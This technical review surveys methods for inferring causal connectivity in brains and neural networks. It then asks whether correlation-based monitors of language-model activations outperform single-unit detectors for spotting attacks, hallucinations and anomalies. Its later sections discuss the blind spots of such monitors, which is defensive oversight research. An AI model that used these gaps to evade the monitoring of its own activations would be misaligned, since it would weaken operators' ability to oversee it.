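With 1,000 spikes, researchers can detect an increase of about 4 percentage points. But one of the paper's examples, a slice of mouse cortex with 310 recorded cells, has 95,790 possible directed connections. Even if none existed, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 4,800 false positives. The paper also warns that spike timing cannot establish with complete confidence that a synapse exists unless researchers stimulate or block the cells.

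### Granger causality

Granger causality, a method from econometrics, generalises the idea that causes come before their effects. Unit A "Granger-causes" unit B if A's past helps to predict B better than B's own past does. The usual version compares two linear predictions:

$$B_t = \sum_k a_k B_{t-k} + e_t, \qquad B_t = \sum_k a'_k B_{t-k} + \sum_k b_k A_{t-k} + e'_t$$

The strength of the effect is the logarithm of the ratio between the two error variances:

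$$F_{A\to B} = \ln\frac{\operatorname{var}(e)}{\operatorname{var}(e')}$$

Suppose A takes a new random value with a variance of 1 at every step, and B equals half of A's previous value plus independent noise with a variance of 1. B has a variance of 1.25, and its own past doesn't help predict it. Including A's past reduces the error variance from 1.25 to 1, so $F_{A\to B}$ is ln 1.25, or about 0.22. B's past doesn't help predict A, so $F_{B\to A}$ is zero. The correlation between A and B at the same step is also zero, so Granger causality reveals both the direction and a link that doesn't appear in the correlation matrix.

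This works only if the recording is fast enough. If the researcher records only every other step, B's value at step 10 depends on A's value at step 9, which is missing. Both values of $F$ are then zero, although A still drives B. Brain scans have this problem because they take an image every two seconds, while signals travel between regions in milliseconds.

The measured signal can also have delays of its own. Scanners track blood oxygen, which may respond faster in one region than in another, so the faster region can appear to drive the slower one. *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy* identifies the anatomy of blood vessels as another source of misleading delays. Friston and colleagues cite modelling work in which Granger causality worked despite differences in the blood response, but not when slow sampling and measurement noise were added. They consider the method better suited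 to electrical recordings, which are fast and don't lag behind neural activity. Even with those recordings, the standard method assumes that random fluctuations at one moment are independent of those at the next, which is doubtful in a brain.

Unrecorded common input remains a problem too. If a source reaches A one step before it reaches B, A's past will predict B even if A has no effect on B. Researchers can account for the source by including it in both predictions, but only if they recorded it.

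### Dynamic causal modelling

Dynamic causal modelling starts from explicit hypotheses about what drives what. For each hypothesis, the researcher writes down how hidden states $x$, such as the activity of brain regions, change over time, and how they produce the measurements $y$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x,u,\theta), \qquad y = g(x,\theta) + \text{noise}$$

Here $u$ stands for known inputs, such as the times at which a volunteer saw a picture, and $\theta$ includes the strength of each connection. For brain scans, $g$ describes the blood's slow response, so the model can account for delays that would make Granger causality give wrong results.

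The researcher then compares the hypotheses by their evidence, which is the probability that a model $m$ gave to the data before fitting:

$$p(y\mid m) = \int p(y\mid\theta,m)\,p(\theta\mid m)\,d\theta$$

The integral averages over all the connection strengths the model allows. A model with many adjustable connections can fit almost anything, but it spreads its probability over many possible recordings and so gives less to the actual one. The evidence is therefore highest for the simplest model that explains the data well.

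Hidden states also let researchers test for sources they didn't record. Friston and colleagues describe two analyses of people losing consciousness under the anaesthetic propofol. The first, using Granger causality, found that fast signals between the front and back of the cingulate cortex, a region deep in the middle of the brain, became more predictive of each other. A later study used dynamic causal modelling and found that models with a hidden source in the thalamus explained the recordings better than models with only the recorded cortical areas. Unlike the first study, it could therefore consider common input from the thalamus as an explanation.

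The comparison only ranks the models on the list, so if the true model isn't there, a wrong one will still come first. The list can also become very long. Five regions have 20 possible directed connections, and including or excluding each gives over a million models. Friston and colleagues call the choice of models an outstanding problem for the method. Some pairs of models also predict exactly the same data, so any difference in evidence between them comes from what the researcher assumed about the parameters beforehand.

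### Direction without timing

The third method, from Schiefer, Niederbühl and colleagues' *From correlation to causation* (2018), doesn't use timing. It estimates direction from the covariances between regions at the same moment. Many sets of influences can produce the same covariance matrix, so the method chooses the set with the fewest and weakest connections.

This can work because two units that drive the same third unit leave a trace in the inverse of the covariance matrix. In the linear model with influences $W$, if each private signal has a variance of 1, the inverse is

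$$\Sigma^{-1} = I - W - W^{\top} + W^{\top}W$$

The entry for two units in $W^{\top}W$ is non-zero when they share a target. Suppose A and C each drive B with a strength of 0.5 and have no connection to each other. Their entry in $\Sigma^{-1}$ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If B drove C instead, the entry for A and C would be zero, so a model in which B drives C would need a third connection to fit the data. A preference for few connections therefore selects the correct model, which has only two.

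To find such a model in a larger network, Schiefer and colleagues start with any matrix that reproduces $\Sigma^{-1}$ and rotate it, which changes the connections but not the fit. They search for the rotation that minimises the sum of the entries' absolute values. This sum is a common substitute for the number of connections because it is easier to minimise.

The method was tested on simulated networks of 100 units in which a tenth of the possible connections existed. In one example, with data equivalent to about four days of recording, the estimated connections had an AUROC of 0.98. Plain correlation also scored well, at 0.93, because it could rule out most of the unconnected pairs. But correlation gives the same score to both directions of a link. Its average precision, a measure of how many of the reported connections are real, was 0.54, compared with 0.97 for the new method.

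The method works best when between 5% and 15% of the possible connections exist, and it gets much worse in dense networks of equally strong connections. It did recover a sparse set of strong connections from a background of many weak ones. Schiefer and colleagues also applied it to 20-minute scans of seven people and kept the strongest tenth of the connections in each. Of these 810 connections, 301 appeared in at least four people, compared with fewer than 25 expected by chance. The estimates are therefore fairly consistent, but they may not be accurate, because the method could make the same mistake in every brain. The researchers say they don't know whether the brain's network is sparse enough or its inputs independent enough for the method.

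### Simulated brain scans

Because researchers rarely know the true connections in a human brain, they usually test these methods on simulations. The best-known set is the FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim*, which Smith and colleagues at Oxford published in 2011. Its 28 simulations cover different networks, experimental protocols and flaws in the data, typically with 50 simulated people. Several methods were good at detecting which regions were connected, including partial correlation and a version of the inverse covariance matrix that favours few connections. Direction was harder to recover, and methods based on lags did very poorly. The most damaging flaw was misplaced region boundaries, which mixed signals from different sources.

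The FMRIB Analysis Group had some success recovering direction with Patel's τ, which uses an asymmetry in how often each of two regions is active without the other. But *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI* reports that on one of the simulations, with 50 regions in ten separate groups of five, Patel's τ had an AUROC of only 0.55 for the network's connections. A newer method that fits an explicit model of the dynamics scored 0.95. A large-scale form of dynamic causal modelling was also tried, but it took too long to converge.

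These rankings depend on how the data were simulated. *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* points out that Smith and colleagues generated the data from dynamic causal models. This favours methods that assume similar dynamics. A high score therefore shows that a method works when its assumptions are roughly right, but not whether they are right for a brain.

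### When the model is slightly wrong

*Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (Das and Fiete, 2020) examines what happens when the assumptions are wrong. In a strongly recurrent network, units feed back on one another so much that many unconnected pairs are highly correlated. Das and Fiete found that even sophisticated methods with unlimited data from every cell tend to report connections between these pairs, instead of attributing the correlations to the connections that produced them. The error arises when the model used for inference differs from the network's real dynamics, and they consider such a mismatch inevitable outside simulations.

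Suppose a unit X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Two other units each equal $X + (X^2 - 1)$ plus their own independent noise with variance 1, and neither influences the other. Their correlation is 0.75. A researcher who has recorded X and assumes that all influences are linear will subtract the part of each unit that is proportional to X. But $X^2 - 1$ remains in both, so their partial correlation is 2/3, and the researcher reports a strong connection that doesn't exist. More data won't correct this error, because the estimate converges to 2/3 rather than 0.

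The errors seem to get worse as the coupling gets stronger. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* reports the same pattern for errors caused by unobserved activity. Das and Fiete suggest that using a simple suppressive input to push the circuit far from its usual state might reduce the bias. The method would then be partly an intervention, so it would give weaker support for relying on recordings alone.

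### Systems with known wiring

In *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011) recorded from a small crab circuit whose connections biologists had already mapped. They found Granger causality between unconnected cells, which they attribute to the circuit's strong rhythm. In a regular rhythm, one cell's past predicts another's future whether or not the two are connected. In models of the same circuit, they found no direct relationship between a synapse's strength and the strength of its Granger causality, which also depends on the properties of the receiving cell.

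Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as it started up three video games, and recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors. They then averaged the activity within five parts of the chip, much as a brain scan averages over many cells, and calculated the Granger causality between the parts.

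The analysis correctly showed that the decoder, which interprets instructions, influences the status bits, and that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip stores results. But in Donkey Kong it wrongly showed communication between the two halves of the decoder, which work independently, and in Pitfall it failed to show the accumulator's influence on the registers. The researchers could tell the correct results from the incorrect ones only because they already knew how the chip works.

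Like a transformer with frozen weights, this chip has no random noise and can be recorded completely. But averaging over parts of the chip discards most of the recorded information, so the test doesn't show how well Granger causality would work on individual transistors.

### Two studies of spiking networks

Two studies from 2026 simulated networks of nerve cells and tried to recover the connections from the spikes. In Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, the approach is to look only at the fastest part of the correlation between two cells. A direct connection produces a quick peak. A path through a third cell takes longer and smooths the signal again, so its peak is slower. At high frequencies, the correlation between cells $i$ and $j$ is therefore approximately

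$$C_{ij} \simeq V_{ij}\,C_{jj} + C_{ii}\,V_{ji}^{*}$$

where $V_{ij}$ is the direct effect of $j$ on $i$, and $C_{ii}$ and $C_{jj}$ describe each cell's correlation with its own past. (The star marks a complex conjugate, which reverses the direction of time.) Because every connection has a delay, $j$'s effect on $i$ appears only after $j$ fires, and $i$'s effect on $j$ only after $i$ fires. This separates the two directions.

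Common input, meaning shared signals from outside the network, passes through the slow response of both receiving cells, so it fades faster at high frequencies than the effects of direct connections do. Researchers therefore don't have to record every cell. Wakhloo and Mizera simulated 1,000 cells and used 5.6 hours of activity from only 200 of them. Their estimates of connection strength correlated with the true values at 0.86 for excitatory synapses and 0.99 for inhibitory synapses, which were on average four times as strong as the excitatory ones.

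This result is the best evidence that recordings can reveal direction. It requires a network in a steady state whose cells don't fire in synchrony, a delay in every connection, and measurements precise enough to capture the fastest correlations.

In *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 cells in 64 small groups. They varied the network's state by changing how strongly the cells excited one another, how much random input they received and how far their connections reached. They then tried to recover the connections from 200 seconds of activity, using a form of transfer entropy, which generalises Granger causality to nonlinear influences.

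Recovery was generally best between two extremes. When excitation was strong and noise was low, the whole network fired in bursts, and nearly every cell appeared to predict every other. When noise dominated, the cells had too little effect on one another to measure. Under the best conditions and with the strictest threshold, about half of the inferred connections were real. That is much better than chance, since only 1% to 4% of the possible connections existed. In the networks with the shortest reach, a looser threshold found up to 90% of the real connections, but no more than 16% of the inferred connections were real.

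The two studies are compatible, because Wakhloo and Mizera had a recording about 100 times as long and a network in the state their theory requires. But Barjuan and colleagues identify a problem for anyone monitoring changes. A network's inferred connections can change because its activity has moved to a different regime, even though its actual connections have stayed the same.

### Epilepsy

Epilepsy provides a clinical test because seizures often start in one part of the brain and spread. *Increasing robustness of pairwise methods for effective connectivity in magnetic resonance imaging* describes a test on rats bred to have epilepsy. Electrodes inside the brain had shown how activity spread between three regions, and Wang, David and colleagues checked whether methods for analysing brain scans could recover the same directions. Patel's τ did no better than chance. Granger causality and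 dynamic causal modelling were both correct for the rats as a group, after the researchers had estimated and removed the slow response of the blood. In the Oxford simulations, the lag-based methods had done very poorly and Patel's τ reasonably well, so a method's success in one system does not reliably predict its success in another.

In people, surgery can provide a check on a method for locating where seizures start. When drugs fail, surgeons may remove the region they believe is the source. If the seizures continue and the method identifies a different region, that is some evidence for the method.

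Li, Huynh and colleagues (2021) used this check in *Neural fragility as an EEG marker of the seizure onset zone*. They fitted a linear model to short windows of recordings from electrodes in the brain. The model predicted the activity at each moment from the activity just before it. For each electrode, they calculated the smallest change in its connections that would make the modelled activity grow without limit instead of dying away. They called an electrode fragile if this change was small, and hypothesised that seizures start in fragile regions.

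In data from 91 patients who had already been treated, the researchers used the fragility of the region that doctors had identified to predict whether the seizures stopped. Their overall accuracy was 76%. They correctly predicted 43 of the 47 failures, which implies that they correctly predicted only about 26 of the 44 successes. They compare their accuracy with 48% for the clinicians, but that figure is the share of treatments that succeeded, since doctors operate only when they expect success. Predicting failure for every patient would have been right 52% of the time.

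So the method was good at recognising failed surgeries, but it also predicted failure for many patients whose seizures stopped. Surgery is an imprecise test of where seizures start. Removing a region can stop seizures either because they started there or because they had to pass through it, and surgeons usually remove much more tissue than a single electrode records from.

### Which assumptions hold in a transformer

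Lag-based methods assume that an influence takes at least one recorded step, but one layer of a transformer can influence a later layer within the same token. Suppose head A in layer 3 has a new random activation at each token, and the activation of head B in layer 20 equals A's plus unrelated noise. A's past then doesn't help predict B, and Granger causality is zero in both directions, although A drives B at every token.

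Attention can also make the direction look reversed. Suppose head B, in layer 20, responds to digits in the current token, while head A, in layer 3, attends to the previous token and responds if it was a digit. Both heads respond to the same digit, but A always does so one token later. A Granger causality test would therefore indicate that B drives A, which the architecture rules out while the model is reading a prompt.

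An operator can avoid some of these errors by including same-token effects in the prediction and allowing them only from lower layers to higher ones. But Wakhloo and Mizera's method would still not work, because it separates direct from indirect influence by speed. A signal from layer 3 that passes through ten other layers reaches layer 20 at the same token as one that goes there directly.

Common input is harder to deal with. If the operator leaves out the inputs to A's layer, the method may attribute their effect on B to A. If the operator includes them all in both predictions, A can add nothing, because they completely determine its activation. A linear method might still find that A improves the prediction, but only because it failed to capture how A depends on its inputs. This kind of mismatch caused errors in the methods Das and Fiete tested.

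The sparse method doesn't need lags, but it assumes that strong connections are few and private signals are independent. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 attention heads. If every head influenced every head in later layers, about 48% of the possible directed connections would exist, far above the range in which Schiefer and colleagues had good results. Most of these influences may be weak, in which case the method might recover the strong ones. But the residual stream gives many heads the same input, so their private signals are unlikely to be independent unless the operator includes that input in the method's model.

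People use dynamic causal modelling to search for a model of a system they cannot see inside. The operator of a neural network already has its exact equations and parameters, so estimating connection strengths from recordings would replace a known model with an approximate one. It is simpler to run the network with one unit changed.

Text generation supplies some of the randomness that these methods need. Unless the operator has turned sampling off, the model picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities. Given the same text so far, the choice between two tokens is independent of everything else, as in a randomised experiment. By comparing many continuations of the same text, the operator can estimate how a token affects later activations without setting any unit by hand. The comparison does not show which unit carried the effect.

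Timing is probably most useful for agents. When an agent sends a message or edits a file, the action affects the agent's own activity at a later step, and the operator may be unable to rerun the outside world to test alternatives. A lag-based method could then suggest which earlier step to investigate. But even a 200-step task gives only 200 samples, and the agent's activity is unlikely to stay in a steady state as it moves from planning to execution.

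## Whether correlations tell a monitor more than activations do

Software computes a correlation matrix from recorded activations, so the matrix cannot contain anything that the complete recording lacks. Let $H$ be the recording, $R$ the correlation matrix and $Y$ whatever the operator wants to know, such as whether a request is an attack. Then

$$I(R;Y)\le I(H;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. But no practical monitor uses the complete recording. A layer of 768 units produces 384,000 numbers over a text of 500 tokens, and the operator has to reduce them to something a detector can handle. Averaging each unit's activation leaves 768 numbers, while correlating every pair leaves 294,528.

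Monitoring correlations between units is worthwhile only if it catches anomalies that averages, ranges and other single-unit measures miss. Otherwise, the operator has no reason to accept the sampling error and false alarms that come with hundreds of thousands of correlations.

### Graph probing

The most impressive result in favour of correlations comes from graph probing, which Zheng and colleagues (not the group that looked for planted triggers) introduced in 2025 and revised in January 2026. They ran about 10,000 web texts through each of several language models. For each text, they correlated every pair of units in one layer across the tokens. They then trained a probe to predict, from a text's correlation matrix, how well the model had predicted that text.

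The usual measure of this is perplexity. If the model gave the token $x_i$ a probability $p(x_i)$ on the basis of the tokens before it, then over $t$ tokens

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln p(x_i)\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

The linear probe multiplies each entry of the matrix by a weight and adds up the results. The MLP probe first forms 32 weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero, and combines the rest. Zheng and colleagues trained the same two kinds of probe on activations as a baseline, and tested all of them on the fifth of the texts they had held back. The scores below are $R^2$, the share of the variation in perplexity that the probe accounted for:

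| Model | Activations, linear | Activations, MLP | Correlations, linear | Correlations, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The advantage persisted in models with up to 14 billion parameters. It was smaller when the probes had to predict facts about what the text described. With GPT-2, the better of the two probes for an artwork's release year scored 0.54 from correlations and 0.34 from activations. For a place's location, the scores were 0.65 and 0.57.

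Zheng and colleagues conclude that correlations contain far richer information about a model's performance than activations do. Because correlations are computed from the activations, they can't contain more information than the full set of activations, but they could contain more than the summary of activations used as the baseline.

### What the baseline left out

The baseline in the tests of time and place was each unit's average activation over the text. Zheng and colleagues call the baseline for perplexity "activation", but it was presumably a similar summary with one number per unit.

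An average over tokens discards how a unit's activation varies from one token to the next. A unit that takes the values 2, 2, 2, 2 has the same average as one that takes 0, 4, 0, 4. Pearson's formula subtracts the average and uses only the fluctuations around it. The two kinds of probe therefore had almost no information in common. One kind used the average levels of single units and the other used the fluctuations of pairs, so the results can't separate the effect of using fluctuations from the effect of using pairs.

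A third summary, each unit's standard deviation over the text, would help to separate them. It describes fluctuations but involves only one unit at a time, and neither probe received it. It may also contain much of the same information as the correlations. In the earlier example, each unit's variance rose along with the correlation when the shared signal grew, so an operator watching either unit alone would have noticed the change in variance.

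The probes also had very different numbers of inputs. Zheng and colleagues used the whole correlation matrix, which for GPT-2 has 589,824 entries, counting each pair twice, while a summary with one number per unit has 768. The MLP probe on correlations has about 19 million weights, compared with about 25,000 for the same design on 768 inputs. With only 8,308 training texts for GPT-2, even the linear probe had enough weights to fit them all perfectly. Memorisation doesn't explain the high scores, though, because it would not have helped on the 2,076 held-out texts. The extra inputs may still help legitimately, because a linear probe with hundreds of thousands of inputs can approximate relations that one with 768 cannot.

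Two of Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that the number of inputs is not the whole explanation. The MLP probe on activations did no better than the linear one, so the averages probably lacked the relevant information rather than containing it in a form too complex for a linear probe. And $R^2$ stayed above 0.6 when they kept only the strongest 1% of the correlations. However, that 1% is about 2,900 pairs, and the strongest pairs can differ between texts, so the selection of pairs also provides information.

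Text length, which ranged from 256 to 1,024 tokens, could be a simpler explanation for part of the result. If two units are unrelated and the tokens independent, the standard error of their correlation is about 0.063 for the shortest texts and 0.031 for the longest. A probe could therefore estimate a text's length quite well from how widely its 294,528 correlations scatter around zero. Models usually predict later tokens better because they have more context, so length may help to predict perplexity. Zheng and colleagues don't report controlling for length.

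The matrices contain a lot of information about the text itself. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues fed the same texts to two models and trained a pair of encoders to match each text's matrix from one model with its matrix from the other. Even for models from different families, the right match outranked a randomly chosen wrong one 87% to 92% of the time. Some of the information the probes use may therefore be information a program could get from the text alone.

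An operator doesn't need a probe to measure perplexity, because the model already computes the probability of every token it reads, and the formula above uses only those probabilities. Predicting perplexity is a useful test of what a summary contains, but an operator cares more about properties that can't be read directly from the model's output probabilities.

### True and false answers

One such property is whether an answer is false. Zheng and colleagues tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with true and false answers. They joined each question to each of its answers to get 5,918 samples, ran these through three small models, and trained MLP probes to tell true answers from false ones. Probes on correlations were up to 9.73% more accurate than the baselines, which included a probe on last-token activations and several published methods for detecting hallucinations.

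They describe this as hallucination detection, and suggest that different patterns emerge when a model "is generating a factual response versus hallucinating". But the models read answers that people had written rather than generating their own, so the experiment shows that correlations differ between true and false text. A model may process a false answer it makes up quite differently from one that someone else supplies, so an operator would need a test on the model's own answers.

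The comparison has other problems. The baseline probe received one token's activations, while the correlations covered the question and the whole answer. Each question had about seven answers, so a random split would put answers to the same question in both the training and test sets, and Zheng and colleagues don't mention preventing this. A question and a one-sentence answer come to perhaps 30 tokens. Even if the tokens were independent, each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.19, so the probe would have to combine many noisy estimates to find a signal.

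They also compared the matrices directly. For more than 80% of questions, answers of the same kind (true or false) produced more similar matrices than answers of different kinds. If truth made no difference, the figure would be around 50%. But true answers to a question often have similar wording, which could produce the same result.

Wording was one of the things that He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, tried to control for. They applied graph probing to three models that answer questions about pictures. Their hallucination test used 2,110 examples, half with a faithful answer and half with a hallucinated one. A graph neural network, which combines information along the links of a graph, classified the correlation matrices. They compared it with one classifier that received only the average of the words' vectors from word2vec (an older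 method that represents each word as a list of numbers) and another that received only the number of tokens:

| Input to the classifier | InternVL3-1B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word vector | 0.664 | 0.654 | 0.649 |
| Number of tokens | 0.500 | 0.633 | 0.642 |
| Correlations | 0.789 | 0.910 | 0.908 |

The figures are accuracies, and guessing would score 0.5. Token count alone reached 0.64, which confirms that faithful and hallucinated answers in such datasets can differ in superficial ways. The correlations did much better, so they contain information beyond length and choice of words, possibly about the picture. Whether "two dogs" is a hallucination depends on how many dogs the picture contains, and neither text-only classifier had any information about that.

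A probe on ordinary activations would also have had information about the picture, but He and colleagues didn't include one. In their other tests, the "linear" baseline was also a probe on the correlation matrix. When the task was to count objects in computer-generated scenes, for example, the graph network was 96.3% accurate and the linear probe 92.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. This result compares two ways of analysing correlations, so it doesn't show that correlations worked better than activations.

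He and colleagues present the hallucination result as evidence of "informativeness rather than as a competitive hallucination-detection system". The accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because they report the best test result from any point in training, which amounts to using the test set to decide when to stop. The answers again came from the dataset, not from the models.

### Removing the hubs

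The pattern of correlations between a network's units can be informative about the network even if the network doesn't depend on it. Zheng and colleagues tried to show that language models do depend on this pattern. They defined a unit's degree as the strength of its correlations with all the other units, and called the units with the highest degree hubs. In two Qwen2.5 models, nearly 40 of the top 50 hubs were hubs for every text.

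They then set 1% of the units in the middle layer of each of five Qwen2.5 models to zero on every token and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing random units lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and removing the most active units lowered it by at least 20%. Removing the hubs lowered it even more, by between 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest. Removing the units with the lowest degree had relatively little effect. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 11.73% of its accuracy when they removed the bottom quarter of one layer.

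So a unit's degree is a good guide to how much the model depends on it, and a better one than its activation level, which could help in deciding which units to watch. But the experiment removes units along with all the information they carry. Suppose a later layer uses information about whether the text is computer code, and one unit represents this especially clearly. Hundreds of other units also respond somewhat to code, so this unit correlates with all of them and is a hub. Removing it would damage the model because the later layer loses that information, whether or not anything in the model depends on the correlations.

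Fixing a unit at zero can also be a drastic change. Correlation doesn't depend on a unit's average, so a hub's activation might normally stay close to 50, in which case later layers would never normally receive a zero from it. Replacing each hub's activation with its average would be a less disruptive test.

Some hubs may not reflect a lasting relation between units. Suppose two unrelated units each have a variance of 1 over a text of 1,000 tokens. If both jump to 50 on one token, their covariance rises to about 2.5 and their variances to about 3.5, so their correlation becomes 0.71. If they jumped together at the start of every text, they would be hubs in every text, despite being unrelated on the other 999 tokens. Recomputing the correlations without the most extreme tokens would show whether this happens.

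He and colleagues came closer to testing a correlation itself. They picked the most strongly connected pair of units and replaced one unit's activity with its partner's activity, the partner's activity multiplied by −1, or random values. Copying the partner did little harm and sometimes helped slightly. Random values did moderate harm, and the reversed activity did the most. They concluded that the model depends on the sign and alignment of the two units' activity.

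The same ranking would arise if the model depended only on the one unit they altered. For two standardised units with a correlation of $r$, the average squared change in that unit is

$$2(1-r),\qquad 2,\qquad 2(1+r)$$

when the researcher replaces it with its partner, with unrelated values, and with its partner reversed. At a correlation of 0.9, these come to 0.2, 2 and 3.8. Copying a highly correlated partner barely changes the unit, and reversing it changes the unit a great deal. The damage follows the size of the change.

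A fairer test would disturb each unit by the same amount in every run. The researcher could add the same random noise to both units in one run, and in another run add it to one and subtract it from the other. Only the first run would preserve the difference between the units. If only the second run harmed the model, the relation between the units would matter.

He and colleagues also scaled the activity of individual hubs up and down, and performance fell in both cases. They infer that these units work within a narrow range of activity. If so, an operator could detect the problem by checking whether each hub's activity is within its range, without computing any correlations.

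### Groups of units and changes over time

Correlations might also be more useful for choosing what to monitor than as the quantity being monitored. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) describes an approach of this kind in a spiking network that classified small photographs. Like nerve cells, the units in a spiking network either fire or stay silent at each step. For each unit, the researchers found all the units in the previous layer whose firing correlated with it more strongly than chance would explain. They then kept these groups fixed and counted how many members of each group fired together on each image.

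A typical unit almost never fired until between 5% and 16% of its group fired at once, after which its chance of firing rose steeply. Random noise or adversarial changes to the images disrupted this relation, especially in the early and middle layers. But once correlations had defined the group, classifiers that used only the number of active members predicted the unit's firing almost as well as classifiers that also used which members were active.

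The researchers also shuffled the network's weights, which destroyed what it had learned. In the early and middle layers, the overall distribution of correlations and the share of significant ones stayed largely the same, so a monitor that tracked only this distribution could have missed the destruction. Single-unit activity changed dramatically. About 90% of units normally fired often enough to analyse, but after the shuffle under 40% did in one of the two pairs of layers examined, and under 10% in the other. Noise in the images also lowered firing rates. The researchers trained a classifier to detect adversarial images from the group counts, but they report neither its accuracy nor a comparison with firing rates.

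In a language model, correlations may contain useful information in how they change during a text. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, borrowed two measures from research on consciousness and anaesthesia and combined them into one index. The first measures how long a channel's fluctuations persist, one channel at a time. The second concerns all the channels together. It filters each channel to leave only slow waves and finds the phase $\theta_i(t)$ of each wave at each token, meaning how far through its cycle the wave is. With $N$ channels, their alignment is

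$$R(t) = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\,i\theta_i(t)}\right|$$

This equals 1 when all the waves rise and fall together and is near 0 when they are scattered. The $i$ in front of $\theta$ is the imaginary unit. The second measure is the standard deviation of $R(t)$ over the text, which is high when the channels keep moving in and out of step.

Ugail and Howard recorded 128 channels of GPT-2-medium while it generated 256 tokens, 15 times in each of five conditions. The index averaged 0.41 when the model answered reasoning prompts, −0.19 when it answered them with very random sampling, and −0.58 when the prompt asked for endless repetition. It averaged 0.17 and 0.19 when they damaged the model by removing attention heads or adding noise to its weights. Of the comparisons they report, only the difference between reasoning and random sampling was significant after correction for multiple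 comparisons.

This is weak support for monitoring joint activity. The joint measure hardly varied, averaging between 0.039 and 0.041 in all five conditions, and Ugail and Howard don't show how much it contributed to the one significant difference. Very random sampling also produces visibly disordered text, so an operator could detect it from the output. The two damaged models, the closest thing in the study to a hidden fault, did not differ reliably from the healthy one.

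The damage was in the last four of the model's 24 layers and the recordings came from the first half, so the recordings could reflect the damage only through changes in the generated text. The statistics also seem to contain an error. Ugail and Howard report a $t$ value of 2.48 for the difference between reasoning and repetition and call it non-significant, but their averages and standard errors imply a value of about 7.9. Someone would need to recompute these tests before an operator relied on them.

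### Detectors that don't correlate units

Some detectors do well by checking each unit separately. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) records each unit's range of values on normal data, leaving out, for example, the lowest and highest 1%. A new input's anomaly score is the number of units whose values fall outside their ranges.

On 12 tabular datasets, with small classifiers of three sizes, the method had an average AUROC of at least 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the best of 18 other methods, and scoring took about two milliseconds. Another test used 17,664 units of a larger image model. With photographs of space as the anomalies, the AUROC was about 0.96, while the best of three other methods reached 0.68. With optical illusions as the anomalies, it was 0.99, slightly below one of the other methods. For gunshots among ordinary city sounds, it was up to 0.91, compared with 0.80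 for the best competing method.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier argument that a monitor of single units would miss a strange combination of ordinary readings. But such a combination can produce an extreme value in the next layer, where each unit computes a weighted sum of the units before it. In the earlier example of two units with a correlation of 0.9 and readings of 2 and −2, a later unit that subtracts one reading from the other would be almost nine standard deviations from its mean.

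The later unit doesn't have to compute exactly that difference. Suppose many units each compute a randomly weighted sum of the two readings. About 36% of these units would be more than three standard deviations from their means for the readings 2 and −2, but none would be for the unremarkable pair 2 and 2. A monitor could therefore detect the unusual combination by counting the units that far from their means, without computing a correlation.

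This may explain why Hinkamp and colleagues' method beat almost all the other methods on the tabular data even before they had trained the classifier, when its weights were still random. Training improved it further. But the argument weakens as the number of inputs grows. In a layer with 768 inputs, two strange readings contribute little to most weighted sums, much as they contributed little to the total Mahalanobis distance.

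A range check can still miss a change in the correlation between two units if each unit stays within its usual range. Units in the next layer might reveal the change, but only if they combine the two units' activations in the right way. Hinkamp and colleagues did not compare their method with a detector that used correlations from the same units. They also did not test language models, which they suggest as future work.

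Other detectors keep the order of the tokens, which both averages and correlations discard. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) used this order to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They applied the model's final output matrix to the residual stream at selected layers, a technique called the logit lens, to get provisional probabilities for the next token. For each token at these layers, they computed the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when many next tokens are about equally likely. They then measured whether the entropy at each layer tended to rise or fall over the prompt.

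One of their measures is Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs in which entropy rose from the earlier token to the later one, minus the share in which it fell. If the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, entropy rose in one of the six pairs and fell in five, so τ is −0.67. Another measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model.

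About two-thirds of the way through the layers, monotonicity had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and 0.76 on Gemma-7b. Kendall's τ scored between 0.75 and 0.80 on all three. On one pair of datasets, the average entropy scored 0.67, 0.89 and 0.62. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is mainly in the trend. This would support the idea that averaging over tokens weakened the baseline in graph probing, since they recovered a signal from changes over the text without comparing units.

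The fuller results are less clear. On Qwen3-8B, the standard deviation of the entropy, which ignores the order of the tokens, did as well as monotonicity at the same layer. On Gemma-7b, the highest entropy in the prompt scored 0.84, better than any measure of trend. On Llama-3.1-8B, the highest entropy at the first layer scored 0.93. The first layer has done little processing, and a longer prompt has more chances to contain a high value, so some of the separation may come from the length and style of the prompts. These scores also seem to use whichever direction of each measure separates the prompts better, which makes them slightly too high.

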